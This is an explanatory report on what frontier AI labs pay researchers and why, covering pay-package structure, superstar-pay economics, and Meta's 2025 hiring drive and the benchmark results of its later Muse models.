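# Can money buy AI research talent? Pay, mission, capital and the race to artificial general intelligence

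## Who are the researchers the AI companies compete for, and how are they paid?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the best in the world. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; those in China include ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They all depend on frontier researchers, the scientists and engineers (not managers or sales staff) who design, train or improve such models. The labs keep hiring these people away from one another, and since 2025 the press has reported offers of more than $100 million to individual researchers.

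Several of the companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, but their definitions and terms differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred the phrase "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay, and Meta named its new research division Superintelligence Labs, after AI that would exceed human ability. So two executives who both say AGI is close may be predicting different things.

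### The work, and why so few people have done it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and much of a researcher's skill lies in using it efficiently.

Before a large training job, researchers try out ideas on small models, where mistakes waste little computing time, then judge which results will still hold when the model is hundreds of times bigger. Others prepare the data by gathering text, code and images, removing junk and duplicates, and deciding how much of each kind to use. In pre-training, thousands of chips then work on a single job for weeks or months while a team watches for broken hardware and signs that the calculation is becoming unstable. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as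 an assistant. In post-training, researchers improve it with examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks such as programming problems that a computer can mark.

Researchers in China call the sum of these choices a recipe. According to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the word covers the model's size, the data mix, the training route and the tricks that matter most. The article puts the compute cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million (about $15 million, at roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar).

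That bill is the main reason experience is scarce. A gifted student can learn the mathematics anywhere, but practising a run on ten thousand chips requires an employer who owns or rents that many. Recruiters in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimate that only about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. 华尔街见闻 reports that people in China who had trained a model on even a thousand chips were already rare in 2024. Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had managed more than 4,000 chips, and when he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away.

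The labs' hiring criteria narrow the pool of candidates. In an advertisement for a training researcher in London, OpenAI asks for people who have already contributed to major training runs and who can evaluate and improve a model's architecture without direction. Most people who meet the first condition work, or used to work, for a competitor.

### Thousands, or a few hundred?

Counts of frontier researchers differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on who is included. The broad count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). It included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", and left out managers, interns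 and anyone in a customer-facing job. Zeki worked from public information, so it may have missed people. It may also have counted too many, since some labs give the title "member of technical staff" to engineers who don't work on training models.

Estimates of how many researchers are in the most sought-after group are mostly hearsay. A headhunter whom 华尔街见闻 names only as York says that 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training effort. A member of ByteDance's personnel department recalls that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. The two guesses roughly agree, but headhunters profit from scarcity, and neither source gives criteria for who counts. "A few hundred" is a fair description of the group that companies pursue hardest in China, but it isn't a measurement, and different companies' lists may not name the same people.

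### Inside a pay package

A pay package combines salary, bonus and shares, and companies and reporters usually quote it as one total over several years. The Chinese commentary *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) points out that salary is paid in cash every month, while the next round of investors sets the paper value of an option, and net worth becomes real only when an outsider offers money for it.

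Salary is the smallest part of pay at the top of the market. A signing bonus is a one-time payment for joining, and companies can use it to get recruits to start sooner. 华尔街见闻 reports that one Chinese AI company gives new recruits three months' bonus if they start within a week of the offer, two months' if they start within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received one and, according to 宁明亮Seerning, said the figure combined various kinds of pay, so both men could be describing the same offers.

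Most of the money is in shares or in options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The employee comes to own these on a set schedule, called vesting. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, and someone who leaves in the first year gets nothing. A company can also add performance conditions, so that some shares vest only if a product ships or the share price reaches a target. Press reports of the largest offers to researchers seldom include these terms, so the reported total may include money the researcher will never receive.

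Some of the total may also compensate for unvested shares, which a researcher forfeits on leaving a lab. If those shares are worth $40 million, the first $40 million of a rival's offer only replaces them, and outsiders who see only the total will overestimate the raise.

*Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports that Meta's top offers were worth up to $300 million over four years. Fortune used generative AI to produce the first draft of the article, and an editor then checked it. Suppose that $20 million of a $300 million offer is cash, paid in equal yearly parts, and $280 million is shares, valued at their price on the day of the offer. Suppose also that if the share price halves, it does so soon after the researcher joins and then stays there.

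| Terms | Received in year one | Received over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Shares vest immediately, price steady | $285 million | $300 million |
| Shares vest evenly, price steady | $75 million | $300 million |
| Shares vest immediately, price halves before the researcher sells | $145 million | $160 million |
| Shares vest evenly, price halves | $40 million | $160 million |

All of these figures are before tax. The same headline package can therefore be worth from $40 million to $285 million in the first year. The share price could plausibly halve, since Meta's shares lost more than 60% of their value in 2022. A researcher whose shares vest at once can sell before a fall, or resign after a year with nearly everything, unless the contract lets the company reclaim some of it. If the shares vest evenly, a researcher who resigns after a year forfeits $225 million.

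Lutz adds that share grants often vested immediately and that some first-year totals exceeded $100 million. A $300 million package that vests evenly over four years pays only $75 million in the first year. If the company instead pays *B* million dollars at the start and spreads the rest evenly over the four years, the first-year total is *B* + (300 − *B*)/4 million dollars, which reaches $100 million when *B* is about 33. The reported first-year totals are therefore possible without a nine-figure signing bonus.

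Meta's shares trade on a stock exchange, so an employee can sell vested ones for cash. Employees of private companies find it harder to sell theirs. Anthropic's shares had no public market until the company listed in November 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Private companies can arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at an agreed price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one such plan in February, citing a person familiar with it. Anyone who sold at that valuation got a certain sum but missed a large rise, as the market valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion by the close of its first day of public trading.

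The listing also showed how much the date of joining matters. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and that the company sold its shares to the public at $83. Each option was worth about $80 on average, or some $144 billion in all, and employees held a further 1.1 billion units of other share-based pay. Cameron also cites an outside estimate, based on a model and not on any filing, that 600 early employees each had holdings above $100 million. If even half that many did, ordinary grants at a company that grew have made more people that rich than all the famous offers of 2025. Most of this wealth was still on paper at the end of the first day of trading, when staff could sell only 10% of their shares (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors'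 AI appetite'*).

### Typical pay in 2026

Ordinary AI jobs are a different market from the frontier labs, where researchers earn a multiple of the ordinary wage. For the wider market, *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that AI skills add roughly 23% to a wage, more than a master's degree adds.

The firmest evidence comes from mandatory company filings, which mostly cover staff as a whole. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's amended prospectus that the average employee cost $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports from the same filing that $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion for the third quarter was share-based pay, for a staff of 5,300. That leaves roughly $450,000 a year per employee for salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax.

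OpenAI's British arm spends more per employee. It employed 110 people on average in 2025 at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (凤凰网, 2026), citing the Guardian, breaks this into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, and gives an average of £1.1 million for the year before. At both companies, shares make up about two-thirds of the cost of an employee.

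These averages mix researchers with lawyers and sales staff. 凤凰网 notes that the top pay at OpenAI goes to researchers, so a typical researcher probably gets more than the mean and a typical employee less. The averages can also understate what employees gain from shares, because accountants generally value a share award when the company grants it. If the share price then multiplies, as Anthropic's did, the employee gains far more than the recorded cost.

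The best documents on researchers' salaries specifically are US visa filings, in which employers must state what they pay foreign specialists. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua gives a range of $245,000 to $685,000 for researchers at OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* confirms the upper figure and stresses that it is base salary, without shares or bonuses. The filings cover only staff on these visas, for which OpenAI made just over 160 new applications in 2025. More widely, Fortune (2026) found that advertised salaries for many roles at OpenAI start above $200,000.

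Press reports are weaker evidence. Futurism's *Well Stocked* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of financial records that put average share-based pay at OpenAI at $1.5 million per worker in 2025, across about 4,000 people. That fits the British accounts reasonably well. Lutz put median pay for a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000 a year in mid-2025, so a $300 million package would equal 750 years of median pay. The median is plausible for a large company with established pay grades. Reports of nine-figure offers rely on unnamed sources and competitors' remarks, and no company has published such a contract.

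Figures for pay in China come almost entirely from headhunters and employees who talk to reporters. 华尔街见闻 reports that an ordinary researcher on large models earns 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($300,000 to $450,000), and the most sought-after new graduates earn 5 million or more. It says 10 to 20 people at each big company earn over 10 million, and a handful on each model team reach 100 million. Recruiters cited by ChinaTechNews give higher figures for mid-level researchers. They say that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI routinely get 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in cash and shares, and that a senior DeepSeek researcher will not consider less than 20 million. Doctoral interns at the largest companies now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from about 10,000 yuan a month two years ago, according to 华尔街见闻.

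## Why would a company pay one researcher more than $100 million?

A package of $300 million over four years costs the company $75 million a year, which would pay about 190 research scientists at Meta's median of $400,000. A company that prefers the one person must believe that the 190 together could not do the same work. Economists worked out how that can be true long before frontier labs existed, while studying why performers and chief executives earn what they do.

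### Small differences on a large base

Sherwin Rosen gave the basic explanation in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reduces it to two conditions in its essay *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026): one person's work must reach a large market, and quantity must be a poor substitute for quality. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, but a film can reach everyone who wants to see it. Actors at the 90th percentile in the United States therefore earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

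AI researchers seem to meet both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a better training method can improve the model for all of them. Labs also have too little compute to try every idea, so choosing the right experiments matters more than having many people to propose them. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets useful results from two of them, and a superstar gets them from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all find the same two results. But if they had different ideas, hiring more of them could make up for not having a superstar, and the case for the $75 million would be weaker.

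Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, turned the idea into a formula. In their model, a manager of talent *T* adds *C* × *S* × *T* to a firm of value *S*, where *C* is a constant for how strongly talent affects earnings. Because the gain grows with the size of the firm, the largest firm outbids everyone for the best manager, the second-largest gets the second-best, and so on. If *n* is the rank of both firm and manager, and *w* is pay, then

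*w*′(*n*) = *C* × *S*(*n*) × *T*′(*n*)

The prime marks the change from one rank to the next. A slightly better manager earns extra pay equal to the extra talent multiplied by the size of the firm bidding. Pay at the top is the sum of these steps from the bottom of the market up, so it depends on the size of other firms as well as the manager's own firm.

Gabaix and Landier then fitted the model to large American companies. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns more than six times as much. Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, also concluded that pay differs mainly because companies differ, and that differences in ability are small.

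If the model is right, pay should rise and fall with the value of companies, and it has. Both grew about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that company values fell 17% and pay fell 28% from 2007 to 2009, and that values then rose 19% and pay rose 22% by 2011. Some economists think instead that executives exploit weak boards to overpay themselves. Gabaix and Landier accept that this probably matters for the most extreme packages, since their own theory describes average pay. It is a less likely explanation for researchers, who have no influence over the board of a company they haven't joined. Gabaix and Landier also warn that if a few firms overpay, competition can raise pay at all the others, which is more relevant to AI.

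### The break-even calculation

For a researcher, the large base is the lab's research compute. Suppose a lab spends *K* dollars a year on compute and a new researcher makes that compute more productive by a fraction *g*. The gain is worth *gK* a year, so a package that costs *P* dollars a year breaks even when *g* = *P*/*K*.

| Yearly research compute | Gain needed to cover $75 million a year | Value of a 1% gain |
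|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 37.5% | $2 million |
| $2 billion | 3.75% | $20 million |
| $20 billion | 0.375% | $200 million |

The top and bottom rows could be the same company three years apart. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving users. If Anthropic's split is the same, its research compute cost about $217 million in 2023 and now costs nearly $20 billion a year. To justify being paid $75 million a year, a researcher there would have had to make research about 35% more productive in 2023, but would have to add less than 0.4% today, equivalent to saving about 33 hours of wasted research computing a year.

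The formula overstates the case for hiring the star because it compares that with hiring no one. If another candidate would accept $2 million a year and make research 1% more productive, the star must make it about 1.37% more productive to justify the extra $73 million. The formula also values extra productivity at the price of compute, which is too low for a lab that can't get enough chips and too high for one with idle chips.

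A lab also cannot keep making such hires indefinitely. Fifty of these packages would cost $3.75 billion a year, and the researchers would together have to make research almost 19% more productive to justify the cost. Epoch AI's essay on superstars cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each additional researcher of the same quality adds exponentially less, because they all search the same stock of undiscovered ideas.

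In *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2025) made a looser version of the argument. Salaries take 70–80% of spending at a typical software startup, but only a small fraction at a company that trains large models. Meta was planning $66 billion to $72 billion of capital spending that year. Ng suggested that a company spending tens of billions on chips could reasonably spend a tenth as much on the people who use them. This explains how Meta could afford the pay packages, but showing that they were worth the price would also require an estimate of how much value the researchers add.

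Growing compute budgets raise pay even for researchers who are no better than before. Suppose one lab spends $20 billion a year on research compute, another spends $10 billion, and both want to hire someone who would make research 1% more productive than the next-best candidate would. That person is worth an extra $200 million a year to the richer lab and $100 million to the poorer one, so the richer lab can win by offering slightly over $100 million. If the poorer lab then doubles its budget, the price of hiring the same researcher rises to nearly $200 million.

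### Know-how, and keeping it from a rival

A new researcher also brings tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to write down. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier labs spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. Someone who took part in those experiments knows which ones failed, so a new employer can avoid paying to repeat them. A large failed experiment can cost $15 million in China, and avoiding five of that size a year would cover the $75 million package.

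ByteDance, for example, hired Zhou Chang in late 2024 for about 10 million yuan a year, according to 华尔街见闻. Zhou had led pre-training at Alibaba for models that handle images and video as well as text. The article credits Zhou with quickly improving ByteDance's models and laying the groundwork for Seedance, its popular video generator. This is a success story told in hindsight, and it's impossible to know how ByteDance would have done without Zhou.

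Know-how of this kind also loses value quickly, because methods spread as people change jobs and no company keeps its lead for long. The same article reports that some candidates describe their team's methods to a competitor during the job interview, so the competitor can learn a good deal without hiring anyone. But an interview can't transfer the judgement needed to rescue an unstable training run, so a lab has to hire the researcher to get it.

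Some companies hire partly to weaken a rival. An employee of one large Chinese company told 36Kr, the Chinese technology news outlet behind the 华尔街见闻 article, that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to recruit each one. If they won't join, the company encourages them to found startups and offers to help them find investors, since the competitor loses them either way. The tactic works only if those people are hard to replace. ByteDance protects itself by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so one can take over if a rival hires the other.

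In a race, hurting a rival can be worth a lot. If coming first were worth $1 trillion more than coming second, raising the chance of coming first by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. But nobody can estimate the chances that precisely, so this reasoning can justify almost any price. Epoch AI's essay adds that the spending may do society little good, and compares it to the huge sums that high-frequency traders spend to trade slightly faster.

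### How well can a lab judge what it is buying?

The case for paying this much depends on an estimate of how much value the researcher will add. Suppose someone is worth $60 million to each of five labs, and the labs' estimates are $20 million, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million and $100 million. The average estimate is right, but the lab with the highest one wins. Its last competitor drops out at $80 million, so it pays about that much and overpays by $20 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a careful bidder allows for it by offering less than its own estimate.

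The winner's curse is weaker if the researcher is worth more to some labs than to others, because the highest bidder may be the lab with the most compute rather than the one that most overestimated the researcher. It is stronger when the current employer is also bidding, because that employer has watched the researcher work for years and may have a good reason for declining to match an offer.

In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) notes that people of known talent can earn large sums even when that talent is mediocre, because employers haven't discovered what others can do. This could well apply to frontier research, since people can prove they can manage a huge training run only after a lab has trusted them with one. Part of a $300 million package may therefore pay for a proven record, and some people without one might do the job just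 as well.

There is very little direct evidence of how much better the best AI researchers are than the rest. Epoch AI roughly estimates that superstars earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier labs, but the studies of chief executives show that a tiny difference in ability could produce such a gap. Epoch AI also points out that tests of research skill, such as RE-Bench from the evaluation group METR, consist of small, separate tasks, whereas real projects involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination.

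Researchers' judgement about which research is worth doing is even harder to measure. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals that its experts had scored. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had also scored both proposals, and the experts agreed on the better one 83% of the time. That is fairly good agreement, but the experts could agree and still be wrong about which proposal would work. A proper comparison would follow what different researchers achieved with the same compute over several years, and the labs hold the records needed for that.

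### Would the researcher do as well somewhere else?

Even a correct judgement of someone's past work may not predict how well they will do in a new team. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) named his model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and a worker of skill *q* preserves a fraction *q* of its value. Output is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, so one bad worker can spoil everybody's work.

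In a hypothetical project with ten tasks, worth $1 billion if everything goes perfectly, a recruit raises the skill at one task from 0.95 to 0.99. If the skill at the other nine tasks is 0.99, the recruit adds about $37 million to the project's expected value. If it is 0.80, the recruit adds only about $5 million. The weaker team would gain about $70 million if it instead raised each of the other nine from 0.80 to 0.84. Strong teams therefore have the most reason to bid for strong people, and a lab that has fallen behind can't expect to catch up by hiring one star researcher.

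A large training run fits this model well, because one fault in the data can ruin months of work. Early research fits it less well, because a lab can try many ideas and keep only the best.

The best evidence on what happens when stars move comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It defined stars as analysts ranked among the best by *Institutional Investor* magazine, based on votes by professional investors. In the year after a move, 46% of stars did poorly, even though most stayed in New York, followed the same industry and served the same clients. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Within three years, 36% had left the bank that hired them, and another 29% left in the two years after that.

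*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that performance fell most among analysts who moved alone or to less capable firms. Those who moved between similar firms recovered after two years, and those who joined better firms or brought teammates with them had no significant decline. Groysberg added in a later column, *Transferable skills?* (2011), that women often kept up their performance after a move, partly, he argued, because they had relied less on networks inside the old company.

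Some of the decline may reflect timing, if banks hired analysts at their peak and a few would have slipped anyway. Client votes measure reputation as well as quality. Still, an AI researcher probably depends on the employer more than an analyst does, because the work requires its code, data and chips. A researcher who leaves the best-equipped lab for a weaker one is in the same position as the analysts who did worst.

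Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria report that when a bank announced that it had hired a star, its share price fell by 0.74% on average, a loss of about $24 million for shareholders. They think many investors believed that the banks were overpaying, which would be the winner's curse, although investors may also have expected more expensive hires to follow. In 1987, Prudential Securities tried to join the top group by hiring 12 star analysts and 30 senior bankers in five months, paying more than anyone else on Wall Street. It soon ran up losses and fired a quarter of the stars.

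### What colleagues gain and lose

A star can also make other people better, which a count of the star's own results wouldn't include. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured this effect by tracking the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. It covered 5,267 pairs of star and co-author, and compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose star co-authors had not died. Because nobody could have planned for the deaths, any change afterwards was unlikely to have another cause.

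After a star researcher died, co-authors published 5–8% less per year, in a measure that gave more weight to papers in widely cited journals. The decline took three or four years to become clear and appeared permanent. It reached 12.2% among co-authors whose research topics were closest to the star's, but was no larger for those at the same institution than for those far away. The star's connections to the main funding agency also made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

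The average star in the study had 47 co-authors, so a loss of 5–8% each adds up to the work of two to four people. If the lower figure applied at a frontier lab, and a star's close collaborators directed a tenth of $20 billion in research compute, the star's effect on them alone would be worth $100 million a year. That is a big assumption, because the study covers university professors who ran their own laboratories, and Azoulay and colleagues say that collaboration may work differently in fields that depend more on expensive equipment.

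Colleagues may also resent a newly hired star. At the investment banks, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria found that managers avoided star recruits and kept information from them, and that loyal staff became bitter when the newcomers got more resources. One head of research told them that "hiring a star analyst resembles an organ transplant", because the body may reject the new organ. The management magazine strategy+business describes a study of analysts' rankings from 1996 to 2001, which found that adding stars made teams more effective up to a point and less effective after that.

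There is less evidence from AI companies, and most of it is anecdotal. 华尔街见闻 describes a dinner in China at which researchers guessed that a former colleague had got a 50% raise by changing jobs. The colleague's pay had actually tripled, from 1 million yuan to 3 million, and by the end of the meal everyone there had revised their idea of their own worth. At the end of 2025 ByteDance increased its bonus budget by 35% and raised the maximum pay for every grade, partly because the pay of its best-paid researchers no longer fitted the old scale.

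The break-even calculation should include raises like these. If hiring one person for $75 million a year leads a lab to give 500 others an extra $200,000 each, the hire costs $175 million a year in total. To break even, a lab with $20 billion of research compute then needs a gain of 0.875% instead of 0.375%, which may still be achievable, while a lab with $200 million of compute would need 87.5%.

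## What did Meta get for the money it spent on researchers in 2025?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the clearest test of whether expensive researchers are worth the money. It had fallen behind its competitors, hired a group of their well-known researchers within a few months, and has since released models that outsiders can compare with those of other companies.

Meta's trouble began in April 2025 with Llama 4, the latest in a family of models that anyone could download for free. Critics widely panned it as a dud (*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that it had used special unreleased versions to get higher test scores than the public version could reach. According to Fortune (2026), a Meta executive denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the model on the test questions. Meta then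 delayed Behemoth, a larger model, because its leaders doubted that it was good enough.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took over the recruiting. He invited researchers to his homes in Palo Alto and at Lake Tahoe and wrote to others directly. One of them thought the message was a hoax and didn't answer for several days. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge, and named 11 recruits in a memo to staff.

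### Offers, refusals and acceptances

Most of the well-known pay figures from that summer are offers, and very little is known about what anyone accepted. The Decoder (2025), citing Wired, reports that Meta made at least ten offers of up to $300 million over four years to people at OpenAI, mainly for leadership roles. If ten people had accepted the maximum, Meta would have owed them $3 billion, but nobody has reported that they did.

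Meta disputed Sam Altman's claim about $100 million signing bonuses in more detail internally than in its public denial. In a leaked internal meeting, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman "dishonest" and said that only a few leaders had received very large offers and that Altman was making counter-offers to keep people. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, wrote that he had not received a $100 million signing bonus.

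Beyer came with two colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. All three specialised in computer vision and had worked at Google DeepMind. They had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only in late 2024. Days later Meta hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, also from OpenAI. Fortune reported that Yu had led OpenAI's perception team. According to The Decoder, the four had worked on core models including o1 and o3, which reason through a problem before answering. An OpenAI engineer called their departure a "huge loss" in a post that has since disappeared.

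Meta's recruits from OpenAI moved with teammates but joined a weaker company, so the research on Wall Street analysts gives conflicting predictions for them.

Matt Deitke's case shows that refusing an offer could lead to a higher one. Deitke was 24, had worked on a model for text and images at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and had co-founded a startup called Vercept. According to press reports, he turned down $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted about $250 million over four years. That is about 15 times the $16.5 million Vercept had reportedly raised. His earlier employers were small compared with frontier labs, so Meta seems to have paid more for his promise than for experience with huge training runs.

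Andrew Tulloch refused a much larger sum. He had spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarised in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), Meta's offer could have been worth up to $1.5 billion, but only with the highest bonuses and exceptional growth in the share price. Some months after declining, he joined Meta on terms that neither side disclosed, and in September 2026 he announced that he was leaving. The $1.5 billion is the maximum value of the offer he rejected, though some articles treat it as money he received. His actual package may have been much smaller.

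Some companies also turned Meta down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, would not sell his new company, Safe Superintelligence, though Meta did hire another of its founders, Daniel Gross. Meta's talks to buy Thinking Machines Lab and the search company Perplexity failed over price and strategy. Some of the individuals who hesitated doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta as they had at OpenAI.

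### Reorganisations and departures

Meta kept rearranging the division after the recruits arrived. In August 2025 it split the new labs into four groups. Wang ran TBD Lab, which builds the large language models, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, ran the products group. The other two groups handled longer-term research and computing infrastructure.

In October Meta cut 600 jobs from the division, which employed about 3,000 people that year. If those 600 people earned the $400,000 median for a Meta research scientist, the cuts saved about $240 million a year, slightly more than the annual cost of three $300 million packages spread over four years. Many of them probably earned less.

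Yann LeCun, one of the best-known scientists in the field, left the next month. He had set up Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, and he later founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Meta may have lost him because of its new strategy, but he was not one of the expensive recruits it had hired in 2025. Some candidates had already seen a conflict between LeCun's views and Zuckerberg's plans.

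In March 2026 Meta created another AI engineering organisation, led by Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth, not Wang. Kahn writes that many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets by keeping product work going while Wang pursued longer-term research.

Then some of the recruits left. Jiahui Yu announced on 14 August 2026 that he would start a company, less than fourteen months after Meta had hired him. He said he wanted to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but did not say what. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 guesses in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) that Yu was one of the people with a $100 million package, and notes that Ruoming Pang, another prominent researcher, had also left.

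Tulloch's exit followed in September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he waited to leave until Meta had launched Muse, its new AI assistant. He told colleagues the day after the launch and did not say where he was going. He had joined some months after the summer of 2025, so he stayed for about a year at most.

Both men therefore completed some work before leaving. Yu had helped to set up TBD Lab, and his team produced Meta's first new language model as well as its image and video generators. How much Meta paid for that year of work depends on the vesting terms. If their shares vested immediately, Meta may have given them four years' pay for one year of work.

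Meta also continued to hire. Luke Metz, another founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left OpenAI for Meta in August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. A list of departures alone would make Meta look worse at keeping people than it is. Calculating a fair retention rate would require the names and dates of everyone it hired.

### How good are the Muse models?

The first model from the new labs was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Some accounts give July, probably because version 1.1 came out that month.

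Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines many tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Muse Spark scored 52, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher.

The comparison with Llama 4 exaggerates the improvement, because part of the 34-point gain came from adopting a technique that competitors already used. Llama 4 answered immediately, whereas Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, able to work through a problem in steps. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Several of Meta's recruits had built such models at OpenAI and may have helped Meta build one, but Meta would surely have tried without them.

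Muse Spark's performance was also uneven. Artificial Analysis ranked it second among the models it had tested on questions about images, and in Meta's own results it beat all its main rivals on a hard health test. It did worse on long tasks that involve using software and making a series of decisions. Meta acknowledged gaps in such tasks and in coding.

Meta then improved the model quickly, releasing version 1.1 in July, 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September. By then, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Muse Spark was about as good at coding as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when each ran in its own company's coding software.

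Scores from different months are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. The April version of Muse Spark scored 52 at its launch but only 43 on the index in use in July. The gap between Meta and a leading rival on the same version of the index is a safer measure. The figures for the first half of the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), those for September from *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and Muse Wonder's score from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

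| Time of comparison | Meta's model | Score | Rival | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, using April's models | Muse Spark | 43 | GPT-5.4 | 51 | 8 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 18 |

In September Meta came close to the lead with a model that scored 62, but only selected partners could use it. The public version scored 61. In November Meta was far behind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Google released a slightly better model the next day.

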